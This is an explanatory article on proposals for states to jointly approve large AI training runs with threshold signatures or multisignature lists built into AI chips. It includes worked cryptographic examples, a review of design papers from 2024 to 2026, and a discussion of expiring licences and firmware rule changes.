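# Threshold cryptography and multi-state authorization of large AI training runs

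## The proposal and the parts it is built from

Multi-state authorization is a proposal for controlling the largest AI training runs. AI chips would start a run above an agreed size only if enough of the states holding keys had approved it cryptographically. The proposal relies on threshold cryptography, which divides a power such as signing among several parties so that a set number of them must act together. Organisations in other fields have run shared-key systems for years, but the application to AI chips exists only in a small group of design reports and policy papers that began to appear in 2024.

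### Large training runs

Today's AI models consist largely of weights, the numbers that determine what output a model gives for an input. Training sets the weights by running examples through the model, measuring the error, adjusting the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeating the cycle a great many times. A training run is the computation that produces a model's weights. Engineers measure its size by counting arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations, or FLOP. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and the run for its successor GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

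A training run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than 30,000 years on a single chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP per second, a plausible pace for a recent AI chip. Developers therefore divide large runs among thousands of specialised chips that do many multiplications in parallel. The chips must keep combining their results throughout training, so developers connect them with very fast links.

At that speed, 100,000 chips together perform 10^20 operations per second, so a run of 10^27 FLOP lasts 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The table gives the time the same cluster would need for other amounts of computation, assuming no breakdowns.

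| Computation | Size in FLOP | Time on the 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 × 10^21 | 20 seconds |
| Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 10^25 | 28 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 2.3 days |
| Usual threshold for extra scrutiny in 2024 | 10^26 | 11.6 days |
| The example run | 10^27 | 116 days |
| A run that Belfield thought possible by 2030 | 2 × 10^29 | 63 years |

The law presumes that a general-purpose model above the European threshold poses systemic risk (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). The 10^26 figure comes from Belfield.

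A cluster of this size is hard to hide, but it holds only a small share of the world's chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, so 100,000 would be about half of one per cent. They also equate 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips with roughly 10 megawatts of power, the level above which they consider satellite detection reliable. At that rate, the example cluster would draw about 100 megawatts.

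Chips attract regulators because the other ingredients of AI (data, algorithms and finished models) are easy to copy and send across borders as files. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing hardware is different: large clusters are detectable, owners can exclude people from using them, their output is countable, and very few companies can make the chips. The small number of chipmakers matters most here, because a rule built into a chip has to be added before the chip leaves the factory or, at the latest, before its buyer has sole control of it.

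### Keys, signatures and hashes

A government's approval must reach the chip in a form the chip can check and the chip's owner cannot forge. Digital signatures already do this on most of the internet.

A signer first generates a pair of keys, which are very large, mathematically related numbers. The signer keeps the private key secret but can give the public key to anyone, because calculating the private key from it would take an unachievable amount of computation. To sign a message, the signer feeds the message and the private key into a fixed procedure, which produces a short string of digits called the signature. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message. The check succeeds only if the matching private key signed exactly that message, so a signature copied from one document to another fails.

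An AI chip would thus need to store only public keys. Its owner could read them all and still be unable to produce an approval. However, the owner might try to replace them with public keys they had generated themselves, so the storage has to resist changes.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. Signing procedures usually work on the hash rather than the full document. Hashes also let a developer commit to a file without revealing it. A company could hand over the hash of its training code, keep the code private, and let an inspector confirm months later that the code on file is the code it committed to. The match would not establish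 that the company had run that code.

### The proposal at work

The five key holders are A, B, C, D and E, and the chips accept a run once any three of them have approved it. This is a 3-of-5 rule. In general, an m-of-n rule requires approval from any m of the n key holders.

A company in state A wants to carry out the 116-day run. It sends all five governments a request with the run's size, the chips it will use and the dates. Each government examines the request and either signs or declines. If A, C and D sign, the company loads their approval into the cluster, a small trusted processor beside each chip checks it against the stored public keys, and the run begins. If only A and C signed, the chips would not start. The approval can be three separate signatures or one joint signature made from three shares of a split key; the effect is the same for the company.

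However powerful State A is, it cannot license its own company unless two partners agree. A single rival cannot stop the run either, because blocking it takes three refusals. Runs below the agreed size need no approval, so ordinary computing and small AI projects would carry on as before.

The signatures establish only that these three governments approved this request. Hardware and inspectors have to verify whether the request describes the computation accurately and whether the chips then run that computation and no other.

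### The design papers, 2024 to 2026

The idea reached the policy literature in February 2024, when Sastry and colleagues described distributing control over the "start switch" of large training runs. Under multisignature protocols, chips would begin to process a workload only after all parties had signed it. The parties would not have to be states, and for use within one country the paper mentions regulators, independent auditors or an international body. The proposal's precedent is the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons that requires several authorized people to open it. Sastry and colleagues called the proposal speculative and thought that only extreme scenarios might justify it.

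Supporters say the proposal aims to prevent any state from unilaterally starting a training run with grave consequences for others, and to give every participating state a say in how such AI systems are developed.

Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 paper launched the idea, also raise two objections to it. The first is that everyone who holds a veto gains great power over technical progress, including progress that nearly everybody wants. The second is that signers cannot judge a run without information about it, some of which companies or individuals have good reason to keep private. Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a claim is true without disclosing the data behind it, as a possible remedy for the second problem, but leave it to further research.

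In August 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more general design in *Interim Report*: flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. These are AI chips sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a trusted processor that can apply rules to whatever the chip does. One possible rule would require a valid licence for computations of a certain size. Changing the firmware, and with it the rules, would require signatures from a quorum of k out of n authorized parties. This quorum was a step away from unanimity and is the source of the m-of-n form in the example above. The report also mentions work on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 per unit. It was meant to demonstrate the trusted processor, not to meet all the security requirements, and it did not test approval by several states.

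In September 2024, Belfield imagined a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, among the few states that dominate the making of advanced chips. In the agreement's third phase, members could require multiparty control as one of several hardware features. All parties would have to approve a frontier run, which Belfield calls "akin to distributing a veto". Belfield stresses the practical benefit that a smuggled chip is of little use to a buyer who cannot get the approvals.

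By April 2025 the flexHEG group had explicitly described the multi-state version. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) lists approval by several states for "large new training runs" as an option in case milder measures fail to calm a dangerous rivalry. Companies would first adopt better chip security for commercial reasons, and governments would then require it in some data centres. Only after that, perhaps following a serious incident, would major powers build a shared regime. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is technically feasible, but they concede that early versions may have to compromise on security and that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave by producing chips without the device.

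Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple game-theoretic model that gives conditions under which states would stay in an agreement of this general kind. Other members must detect a defection early enough to hold the defector's chance of winning the race to 75 per cent or less. Participants must also put the risk of catastrophe from uncoordinated development at 10 per cent or more, and must not regard victory as vastly better than the existing balance of power. The model assumes idealised players, and its result depends heavily on how they judge the risk of catastrophe, about which governments publicly disagree.

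Ansari's survey of April 2026 is the most direct assessment of readiness. It sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI into four classes, from currently deployable to speculative. It puts multiparty cryptographic control of training runs in the speculative class, which is reserved for concepts without a clear route to implementation, and states that no prototype exists. Basic questions remain open about how to manage the keys, what happens when a signatory does not answer, who chooses the signatories, and how much delay approval would add. Ansari based the rating on published work rather than laboratory tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

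Related parts are closer to ready, according to the same survey. Ansari says that licences a chip checks cryptographically need research and development but can build on security features Nvidia already sells. The least developed parts are therefore the multi-state layer itself and hardware that could withstand a hostile government with physical access. Ansari also relays an estimate that on-chip mechanisms in general would take 18 months to four years to develop, plus four more years before enough of the new chips are in use. If work began at the end of 2026, enough chips would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

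Later publications do not support a higher rating. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would require an authority's approval before training, three would use licences enforced through chip firmware, and only one contained both. Pre-approval is therefore a fairly common demand, but the comparison covers only proposals, not working systems, and an authority could give approval without keys held in several capitals. In November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other scholars, still described the available verification mechanisms as varying in maturity and called for more research and testing.

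### Official talks in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss the risks of advanced AI, but they are still some way from sharing control of it. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, China and the United States agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, ChinaTechNews.com reported in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

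None of these steps gives one state a say over another's training runs, and the American position makes such an arrangement unlikely. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the Shenzhen summit, President Donald Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

Other governments want to go further. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Leading figures from the major AI developers also asked the US government on 28 July to support work on tools for deliberately pacing frontier development, according to amodo in *AI Verification is needed for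 the US & China to pace AI development*. An oversight body could in principle hold a key, and pacing tools could include chips that run only after receiving signatures, but neither group asked for either.

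## Splitting a key or collecting separate signatures

States A to E could enforce their 3-of-5 rule with any of three constructions. Secret sharing splits one private key into five key shares, and any three states can put the key back together. A threshold signature also uses a split key, but any three states can sign jointly without ever assembling it. A multisignature list gives each state its own complete key, and the chip counts the separate signatures.

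### Shamir's secret sharing

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method of secret sharing in 1979. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line and three points determine a parabola. To let any three members of a group recover a secret number, a dealer draws a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each member a different point elsewhere on the curve.

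Real systems use numbers about 76 digits long. The example here works modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The private key is 11. The dealer picks two random numbers, 5 and 3, and forms

f(x) = 11 + 5x + 3x² (mod 17)

At x = 0 the formula gives the key. Its values at 1 to 5 are the key shares.

| State | x | 11 + 5x + 3x² | Key share (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|
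| A | 1 | 19 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 33 | 16 |
| C | 3 | 53 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 79 | 11 |
| E | 5 | 111 | 9 |

D's share happens to equal the key, but D has no way of knowing that.

To recover the key, A, B and C multiply their shares by fixed weights and add the results. Each weight depends only on the x-values of the states taking part. For A, it is the product of the other two x-values divided by the product of their distances from A's own: (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same rule gives −3 for B and 1 for C, so the sum is

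3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + 1 × 2 = −40

Adding 51, a multiple of 17, gives 11. Other trios use different weights. A, C and D use 2, −2 and 1, which again gives 2 × 2 − 2 × 2 + 1 × 11 = 11.

Two states that pool their shares learn nothing about the key. If C's unknown share is y, the key is 3 × 2 − 3 × 16 + y, or y + 9 modulo 17. Because the dealer chose the curve at random, y is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values, and so is the key. More computing power would not help A and B, since every possible key fits their two shares.

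Secret sharing works well for a secret needed once, such as a backup, but it is the wrong tool for repeated approvals. To sign, three states would have to send their shares to one computer, which would assemble the key and apply it to the request. Whoever controlled that computer could keep a copy of the key and sign the next request alone, and the chips would accept the signature. Even if the states destroyed the machine afterwards, nobody could prove that no copy had left it, so the 3-of-5 rule would depend on trust after the first approval.

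Threshold signatures avoid this weakness. The key stays split even while its holders use it, and a chip can check the resulting signature the same way it checks an ordinary one, according to *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography*, a project page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal cryptographic standards.

### Creating a key that nobody has held

The dealer is a weak point too, because whoever chose 11, 5 and 3 knows the key. A dishonest dealer could also hand out shares that do not lie on one curve, which would leave some groups of three unable to sign later.

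Paul Feldman's verifiable secret sharing, published in 1987, detects bad shares. The dealer raises a fixed public base to each of the three numbers in the formula and publishes the results as commitments. Recovering a number from its commitment means solving the discrete logarithm problem, which no ordinary computer can do in reasonable time at real sizes. The small example can use base 8 modulo 103, where the powers of 8 repeat every 17 steps. The commitments to 11, 5 and 3 are then 23, 14 and 100, and 23 is also the group's public key.

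State B can now test its share of 16 by calculating 8^16 = 13. From the public commitments, it calculates 23 × 14² × 100⁴, which is also 13; the exponents 2 and 4 are B's x-value and its square. If the dealer had sent 15, B would have calculated 66 and known that something was wrong. The states must also confirm that they all received the same commitments. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) requires participants to stop if either check fails. The drawback of publishing commitments is that the key's secrecy then depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem.

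Feldman's check does not stop the dealer from keeping the key. Distributed key generation does, by making every state a dealer:

1. Each state secretly picks a random parabola of its own and publishes commitments to its three numbers.
2. Each state privately sends every other state one point on that parabola.
3. Each state checks the points it receives against the senders' commitments. If a point fails, the recipient complains publicly, and the sender must publish a correct point or leave.
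4. Each state adds its own point to the four it received. The total is its key share.

The five totals lie on the sum of the five parabolas, so the private key is the sum of the five starting numbers. If these were 4, 9, 1, 15 and 16, the sum would be 45, so the key would be 11 modulo 17. No state sees the others' starting numbers, so nobody learns the private key. Anyone can still work out the public key by multiplying the five published commitments to the starting numbers.

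In an abstract for NIST's *MPTS 2023*, a workshop on threshold schemes, Jonathan Katz observed that in most protocols for distributed key generation, a single malicious party can prevent the group from creating a key. Katz proposed a two-round version that succeeds as long as most parties are honest. For the five states, the risk would arise mainly while setting up the scheme, when a government with second thoughts could delay everything by repeatedly failing its checks. The specification by Connolly and colleagues covers signing, but it describes key creation only with a trusted dealer and leaves distributed key generation to other documents.

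### Signing with key shares

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, a type that is easy to split because the signer only adds and multiplies. An ordinary Schnorr signer takes four steps:

1. Pick a random one-time secret r and calculate R, the public base raised to the power r.
2. Hash R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge.
3. Calculate z = r + c × private key.
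4. Publish R and z as the signature.

The one-time secret hides the private key inside z. To verify the signature, a chip raises the base to the power z and checks that the result equals R times the public key raised to the power c.

Since the private key is a weighted sum of key shares, three states can each calculate part of z and add the parts. FROST does this in two rounds, usually through a coordinator. The coordinator receives no secrets, so an international secretariat or even the company applying for approval could serve as one.

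In round one, A, C and D each generate two one-time secrets and send the coordinator commitments to them. In round two, the coordinator sends all three states the request and the full list of commitments. Each state examines the request and confirms that its commitments are on the list. It then hashes the group's public key, the request, the list and its own number to get a binding factor. It multiplies its second one-time secret by that factor and adds its first. Finally, it adds the product of its weight, its key share and the challenge, and returns the total, called a signature share. The coordinator adds up the three signature shares.

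The table continues the small example, with invented one-time secrets and a challenge of 4.

| State | Key share | Weight | Blended one-time secret | Signature share (mod 17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 + 2 × 2 × 4 = 26, or 9 |
| C | 2 | −2 | 11 | 11 − 2 × 2 × 4 = −5, or 12 |
| D | 11 | 1 | 11 | 11 + 1 × 11 × 4 = 55, or 4 |
| Total (mod 17) | | | 15 | 8 |

A single signer who held the whole key and used the one-time secret 15 would have calculated 15 + 4 × 11 = 59, which is also 8 modulo 17. The chip receives R = 8^15 = 66 and z = 8. It calculates 8^8 = 61 and 66 × 23⁴ = 61, and accepts the signature because the two values match, although nobody has assembled the key.

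The binding factor ties each signature share to one request and one set of commitments. This prevents an attack on some earlier threshold Schnorr designs, in which attackers could forge signatures by running many signing sessions at once and combining the answers. If a state uses the same pair of one-time secrets for several requests, its signature shares become simultaneous equations that an outsider can solve for its key share. Each state must therefore delete the pair after use and never restore a signing device from a backup that still contains old pairs.

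If C sent 13 instead of 12, the total would be 9 and the signature would fail. The coordinator could then test each signature share against that state's public data, and only C's would fail. FROST thus lets the coordinator identify the culprit but not complete the signature without C, so the coordinator has to start again with another trio, such as A, D and E. The same happens if a state stops answering, and the coordinator cannot tell from the protocol whether the state refused or lost its connection. Connolly and colleagues point to a separate protocol, ROAST, that wraps around FROST and keeps signing going despite such failures.

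An attacker who controls only the coordinator and two of the five states cannot forge an approval in this setting. The proofs are weaker against an attacker who chooses which states to corrupt along the way. In an abstract for NIST's *MPTS 2026* workshop, Elizabeth Crites describes a plausible attack that implies FROST and similar schemes, unless modified, need an extra mathematical assumption for a full proof against such attackers. The gap hardly matters with five states because there are only ten possible pairs, so choosing targets along the way makes an attacker at most ten times as likely to succeed as guessing a pair at the start. But a scheme with hundreds of signers would have an enormous number of combinations.

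### The multisignature list

The flexHEG designers chose a simpler construction. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode for a guarantee processor that checks whether enough parties have approved a firmware update. The same procedure would work for a training run if the training request replaced the firmware file.

The processor stores a list of authorized signers with their public keys, and the required number of signatures, k. It calculates the SHA-256 hash of the file, then goes through the submitted signatures one by one. It skips any signer who is not on the list or whom it has already counted. It checks each remaining signature against the hash and the signer's stored public key, and counts the signer if the signature is valid. It accepts the file once it has counted k signers, and refuses it if the signatures run out first.

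Suppose that k is 3 and the company submits six signatures:

| Submitted signature | Result | Signers counted |
|---|---|---|
| A, valid | Counted | 1 |
| A, valid, sent again | Skipped as a duplicate | 1 |
| F, valid, but F is not on the list | Skipped | 1 |
| C, damaged in transmission | Fails the check | 1 |
| C, valid | Counted | 2 |
| D, valid | Counted, file accepted | 3 |

C's damaged signature does no harm, because the processor records only valid signatures. The pseudocode recognises duplicates by the signer's name, not by the key, so a government that registered the same key under two names would be counted twice. Whoever compiles the list must ensure that each key appears only once.

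Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority, while a small adjustment within agreed limits might need fewer signatures. They also suggest that an approved update could change the signers or the number required, and that the processor could apply more complex rules. The five states could use such rules to require at least one signature from each of two rival blocs. The pseudocode leaves open the political question of how many signatures to require and from whom.

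### Choosing between the constructions

| | Secret sharing, with the key reassembled | Threshold signature (FROST) | Multisignature list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see which states signed | Those who collect the shares | The coordinator and the signers | Anyone who sees the approval |
| How membership changes | States issue new shares, or a new key if anyone has assembled the old one | States issue new shares; chips keep the same public key | Every chip needs an approved update |
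| What the chip stores | One public key | One public key | Five public keys and the number 3 |
| What the chip checks | One signature | One signature | Separate signatures until three are valid |
| Message rounds among signers | One, to collect the shares | Two | None |
| If one state misbehaves | A false share gives a wrong key; whoever assembles the right one can sign alone | Signing fails and must restart | The chip ignores the bad signature |

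Secret sharing with reassembly is unsuitable because the first approval reconstructs the full key, and anyone who keeps a copy can then sign without further approval. The choice between a FROST signature and a list of separate signatures is closer. A FROST signature looks the same whichever three states made it, so a government could approve a rival's training run without leaving a public trace, but its own parliament could not use the signature to hold it responsible. A list names the states behind every approval. Proving that a state did not sign is harder under either construction. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains the state's private key.

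A chip that stores a single public key cannot detect whether anyone ever split the matching private key, because one state holding the complete key would produce the same signatures as three states acting together. Everyone who relies on the chips, including states outside the group, would have to trust the records of the ceremony that created the key. If the chip instead stores a list of public keys, an inspector can read the five keys and the required number of signatures from the chip itself, but still has to confirm that five different governments control those keys.

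Threshold signatures have a clear advantage when membership changes. The five states could admit a sixth by issuing new key shares and making the old ones useless, without updating any of the 100,000 chips in the example cluster. With a list of keys, every chip would need an update, approved by the existing members, to add the new key.

Threshold signatures also save space, which matters to cryptocurrency networks that store millions of signatures but hardly matters here. With Ed25519, a common signature type that FROST can produce, five public keys take 160 bytes and three signatures take 192. Quantum-resistant signatures are much larger, but they would bring the total to only about 20 kilobytes, and a chip might check them only once in a 116-day run.

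FROST's two rounds could be a burden for a government that keeps its key in an offline HSM, a tamper-resistant device for storing and using keys. The government would have to operate the device twice for each approval and protect the one-time secrets in between. It could prepare commitments in batches, but then it would have more secrets to guard. With a list of separate signatures, each government signs once, when it is ready, without interacting with the other signers.

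The multisignature list is the better default for a handful of mutually suspicious governments approving a few runs a year. It needs no joint key creation, and its failures are easy to understand. A threshold signature makes more sense if the states expect membership to change often or want to keep individual votes confidential.

### Progress towards standards

States that preferred threshold signatures could not yet adopt a NIST standard for them, because NIST is still collecting candidates. The FROST specification, from the Internet Research Task Force, is explicitly informational and not a standard. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited researchers to submit threshold versions of NIST's algorithms and of others. The process has three phases: short previews, full packages and public analysis (NIST, 2026).

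The January workshop opened the preview phase. It drew more than 600 registrations from over 50 countries and included 25 talks on 26 planned submissions. Many speakers came from banks, cryptocurrency companies and universities, mostly in the West, though a researcher from the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute presented part of one plan. By the end of the third preview round in October, NIST had listed 60 entries. Each team that continues must supply a technical specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST had left the deadlines for these packages to be confirmed after the October talks, so the analysis that might lead to official recommendations has not begun.

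### Quantum-resistant threshold signatures

A more basic limitation of FROST is that a sufficiently large quantum computer could calculate the private key from the public key by solving the discrete logarithm problem, then forge approvals without any state's help. AI chips may stay in use for years, and replacing a key built into them could be difficult. Petrie and Aarne therefore recommend quantum-resistant signatures for authorizing changes to flexHEG devices.

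NIST's main standard of this type is ML-DSA, whose security rests on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Signing resembles the Schnorr method. The signer multiplies a challenge c by a secret s₁ and adds a one-time secret y, giving z = y + c·s₁, where y, z and s₁ are long lists of numbers. Large entries in z can reveal something about s₁, so the signer discards any attempt that breaks certain limits and tries again with a new y. One of the limits also involves a second secret, s₂.

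A single signer can make these checks privately, but several key holders must find out whether an attempt passes without revealing their secrets to one another. *TALUS* (Kao and Chang, 2026) identifies the check on s₂ as the reason earlier threshold versions needed many rounds of messages. Researchers have tried several solutions to this problem.

*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA* (Celi, del Pino and colleagues, 2026) describes the design now called Mithril. It splits the key into pieces that add up to the whole and gives each piece to several states. A 3-of-5 rule would need ten pieces, one for each possible trio of states, and each member of a trio would hold a copy of its piece. States A and B together would lack only the piece held by C, D and E, but any three states would have all ten. Because the pieces consist of small numbers, each signer can run the check on its own part. However, the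 number of pieces grows very fast, and an 11-of-20 rule would need 184,756.

Tests show that Mithril is practical for any threshold in groups of up to six parties. At NIST's workshop, its designers reported that signing took under one second across a worldwide network and required less than one megabyte of communication per party. They also proved that Mithril is as secure as ML-DSA, even if most of the parties are dishonest.

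Quorus, from a team that includes J.P. Morgan researchers, runs the checks as a joint computation on the shares. It supports up to about 64 signers but assumes that most of them are honest. This suits a 3-of-5 rule, which already fails if three states collude. Under a 4-of-5 rule, three colluding states should still be unable to sign, and Quorus would not guarantee that. *SplitKey* (Laud, Pankova and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for exactly two signers, with a third party supplying random values in advance. Trilithium is a related published design.

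Kao and Chang's own design, TALUS, moves the difficult check to a stage before the message is known. It works with any number of parties and needs only one or two rounds once a request arrives.

| Design | Signers | Message rounds | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mithril | Up to 6 demonstrated | 3 per attempt | None beyond those of ML-DSA |
| Quorus | Up to about 64 | 16 to 29 | Most parties are honest |
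| Trilithium | 2 | 14 per attempt | A third party supplies random values |
| TALUS | Any number | 1 or 2 | Trusted hardware or an honest majority; regular new keys |

The method that makes TALUS fast also leaks a little information about the key with every signature. Kao and Chang show that an attacker could calculate the key after about a billion signatures. To leave a wide margin against this and against a faster leak, they require a new key after roughly 16,000 signatures. A body approving 100 training runs a year would take 160 years to reach that limit.

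Attacks on the design itself are more worrying. *Key-Recovery Attacks on TALUS* (Niot, 2026) reported a structural flaw in July, and *A Key-Recovery Attack on TALUS-MPC in TALUS v4* (Jo, 2026) described an attack on a later version in August. Niot also helped design Mithril, but other researchers can check the mathematics. Kao and Chang have replaced their original paper with a revision that accounts for Niot's work. Such exchanges are normal for new cryptography, and they are a good reason not to build a months-old scheme permanently into chips.

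Other teams have given up compatibility with ML-DSA. Tanuki needs two rounds and can serve up to 1,024 signers, while Hermine offers distributed key generation and identifies participants who cheat. Both build on Raccoon, a lattice signature that NIST has not standardised. The proposal needs new chips anyway, so their makers could add support for verifying Raccoon-based signatures, but governments would be relying on an algorithm with a shorter record of public scrutiny. Haystack splits an older type of signature built entirely from hash functions, and its signers could use devices as simple as smartcards. However, it needs a trusted dealer, which rival states would find hard to agree on.

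A multisignature list avoids this research problem. Each state can sign with standard ML-DSA, and each chip checks three ordinary signatures. Threshold signatures could still be useful within each state. State A could split its key among a ministry, a regulator and a military command, so that no single office could approve a run on the state's behalf. Each chip would receive one signature from A and count it alongside those from C and D.

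## Four things states could be asked to approve

Whichever construction the five states choose, they must decide what their signatures permit. Proposals for multi-state control use "approval" for four different permissions: to use a chip at all, to carry out one training run, to change the rules that every chip enforces, and to extend rules that are about to expire.

| What states approve | Who asks | What states sign | How often | If no signature comes |
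|---|---|---|---|---|
| General use of a chip (an operating licence) | The chip's owner | The chip's identity and an allowance of time or work | At every renewal | The chip stops or slows down |
| One training run | The developer | The run's size, chips and dates | Once for each run above the agreed size | That run does not start; other work continues |
| A change to the rules | A state, or the body that maintains the firmware | The new firmware, with its rules and expiry date | Whenever the rules change | The old rules apply until they expire |
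| An extension of the current rules | States that cannot agree on a change | A later expiry date for the current version | Only when the rules are about to expire without a successor | All chips lock down or allow only basic uses |

Writers on the subject often treat these as one. Ansari, for example, treats the training-run signatures proposed by Belfield and by Sastry and colleagues as the same mechanism as the operating licences in the flexHEG reports. But the consequences of a refusal are very different. If three of the five states decline to approve a run, one project waits, whereas if they decline to renew operating licences, whole data centres stop, including chips that serve hospitals or run weather models.

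### Using a chip and carrying out a run

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple operating licence. It is a small file that contains the number of clock cycles the chip may run, the identity of the chip, and a licence number that lets the chip reject a licence it has already used. A regulator signs the file. The chip keeps count of its work and halts when it has used up the allowance. (How the chip checks the licence is a matter for the next section.)

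This file doesn't describe the computation, so a government that grants the licence is judging the owner, for example on whether the company has passed an audit or whether its chips are where it claims. This makes the licence a poor way to limit the size of training runs. The example cluster reaches 10^26 FLOP in under 12 days, so a licence lasting 12 days or more would let it pass that threshold unnoticed.

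To control individual runs, states have to sign a description of each one. Petrie and colleagues distinguish this from general licensing and describe an intermediate form, a time-limited licence that covers all of an audited developer's very large runs. With this licence, states would vet the company once instead of examining each run.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, compare two forms of mutual veto. Operating licences are the simpler form, since each bloc could disable much of the others' AI computing by refusing renewal. A veto over training runs that push the frontier is more targeted but harder to implement, because the chip, or someone watching it, has to recognise such a run even when its owner presents it as something else.

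The signers' workload also differs. Five governments might consider a few dozen large runs a year, and officials could read every request. Operating licences for the example cluster alone would require 100,000 files at each renewal, so software would have to prepare them and officials would sign in bulk. Signing each file separately would exceed TALUS's limit on signatures per key during the first renewal.

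### Why permission has to expire

Governments cannot reliably stop a chip by sending it an order, because the owner controls every cable that leads to it. If chips ran until they received a signed "stop" message, an owner who expected one could disconnect the cluster or filter the incoming data, and the chips would keep running. Better cryptography would not help, because the message would never reach the chips.

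Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off switch is a permission that expires. The owner cannot forge a renewal, and blocking one only makes the shutdown come sooner.

The drawback is that chips also stop when a government delays for innocent reasons, such as losing its signing device or closing for a holiday. Licences are easy to deliver. Petrie and Aarne point out that they can travel by any channel, so a data centre kept offline for security could load them from a portable drive. It could also receive frequent renewals through a data diode, which passes data in only one direction, without opening a route for secrets to leave.

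The chip must also measure time without relying on its owner. It can use a secure clock or count its own cycles. With a cycle counter, an owner could leave chips idle, save the allowance and use it later, so Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring usage reports.

Shorter licences let states change their minds sooner but place a greater burden on operators. A state that regretted a three-month licence the day after signing it would have to wait almost three months for it to expire, and in that time the example cluster could perform about 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Similarly, if the states approve all 116 days of a training run at once, they have no dependable way to withdraw that approval on day 40. To keep that power, they would have to approve the run in instalments.

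### Changing the rules and extending them

In the flexHEG designs, the rules are part of the firmware, the guarantee processor's built-in software. A rule could, for example, require signatures from three of the five states for runs above 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who can change the firmware can remove that requirement, so rule changes are the most consequential thing the states would sign.

Aarne and Petrie set out a basic configuration that they consider simple and likely to work:

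1. The makers of each device build in the public keys of a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states.
2. A new firmware version takes effect only if all the approvers have signed it.
3. Each version contains its own lifetime, for example three months, and a clock on the device tracks it. Owners must install a newer version before the time runs out.
4. If the approvers cannot agree on a new version, some fraction of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.
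5. If neither a new version nor an extension arrives, the device locks down or falls back to a minimal set of permissions.

The five states would then need five signatures to change the rules and three to extend them. Requiring everyone's consent makes it hard for one group to turn the rules against another, but it also slows changes and means the rules can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant state will accept.

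Versions have limited lifetimes because owners would otherwise have a strong incentive not to install a stricter one. Aarne and Petrie considered a looser system in which owners only report which version they are running, under threat of retaliation. They found that even if the chips refuse to return to older versions, a state could delay installing new rules until its rivals had installed them, and for a while be the only one able to break them. The first versions might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones could last longer.

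Extensions exist because a deadline would otherwise let any approver shut down everyone else's chips by withholding its signature. In the worst case, a state that had secretly learned to bypass the device on its own chips could refuse to sign anything, shutting down its rivals' computing while keeping its own. If a majority can grant extensions, one state's refusal leaves the old rules in place.

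### Two approvals that contradict each other

Extensions also create an opportunity to cheat. Suppose version 7 of the rules expires on 31 March, and new evidence of danger leads all five states to sign a stricter version 8. States A, B and C then secretly sign an extension of version 7 to 30 June. A loads the extension but not version 8 onto the chips in one of its data centres. Those chips find three valid signatures and continue under the old rules, because they cannot detect that version 8 exists. Protection against returning to an older version does not help, because these chips never left version 7.

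Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, which states could combine, and identify limits to each.

The simplest safeguard against secret extensions is to require more signatures. If four of the five states had to sign, a secret extension would need four conspirators instead of three. But two states could then block an honest extension, where it previously took three, so a minority could threaten a shutdown.

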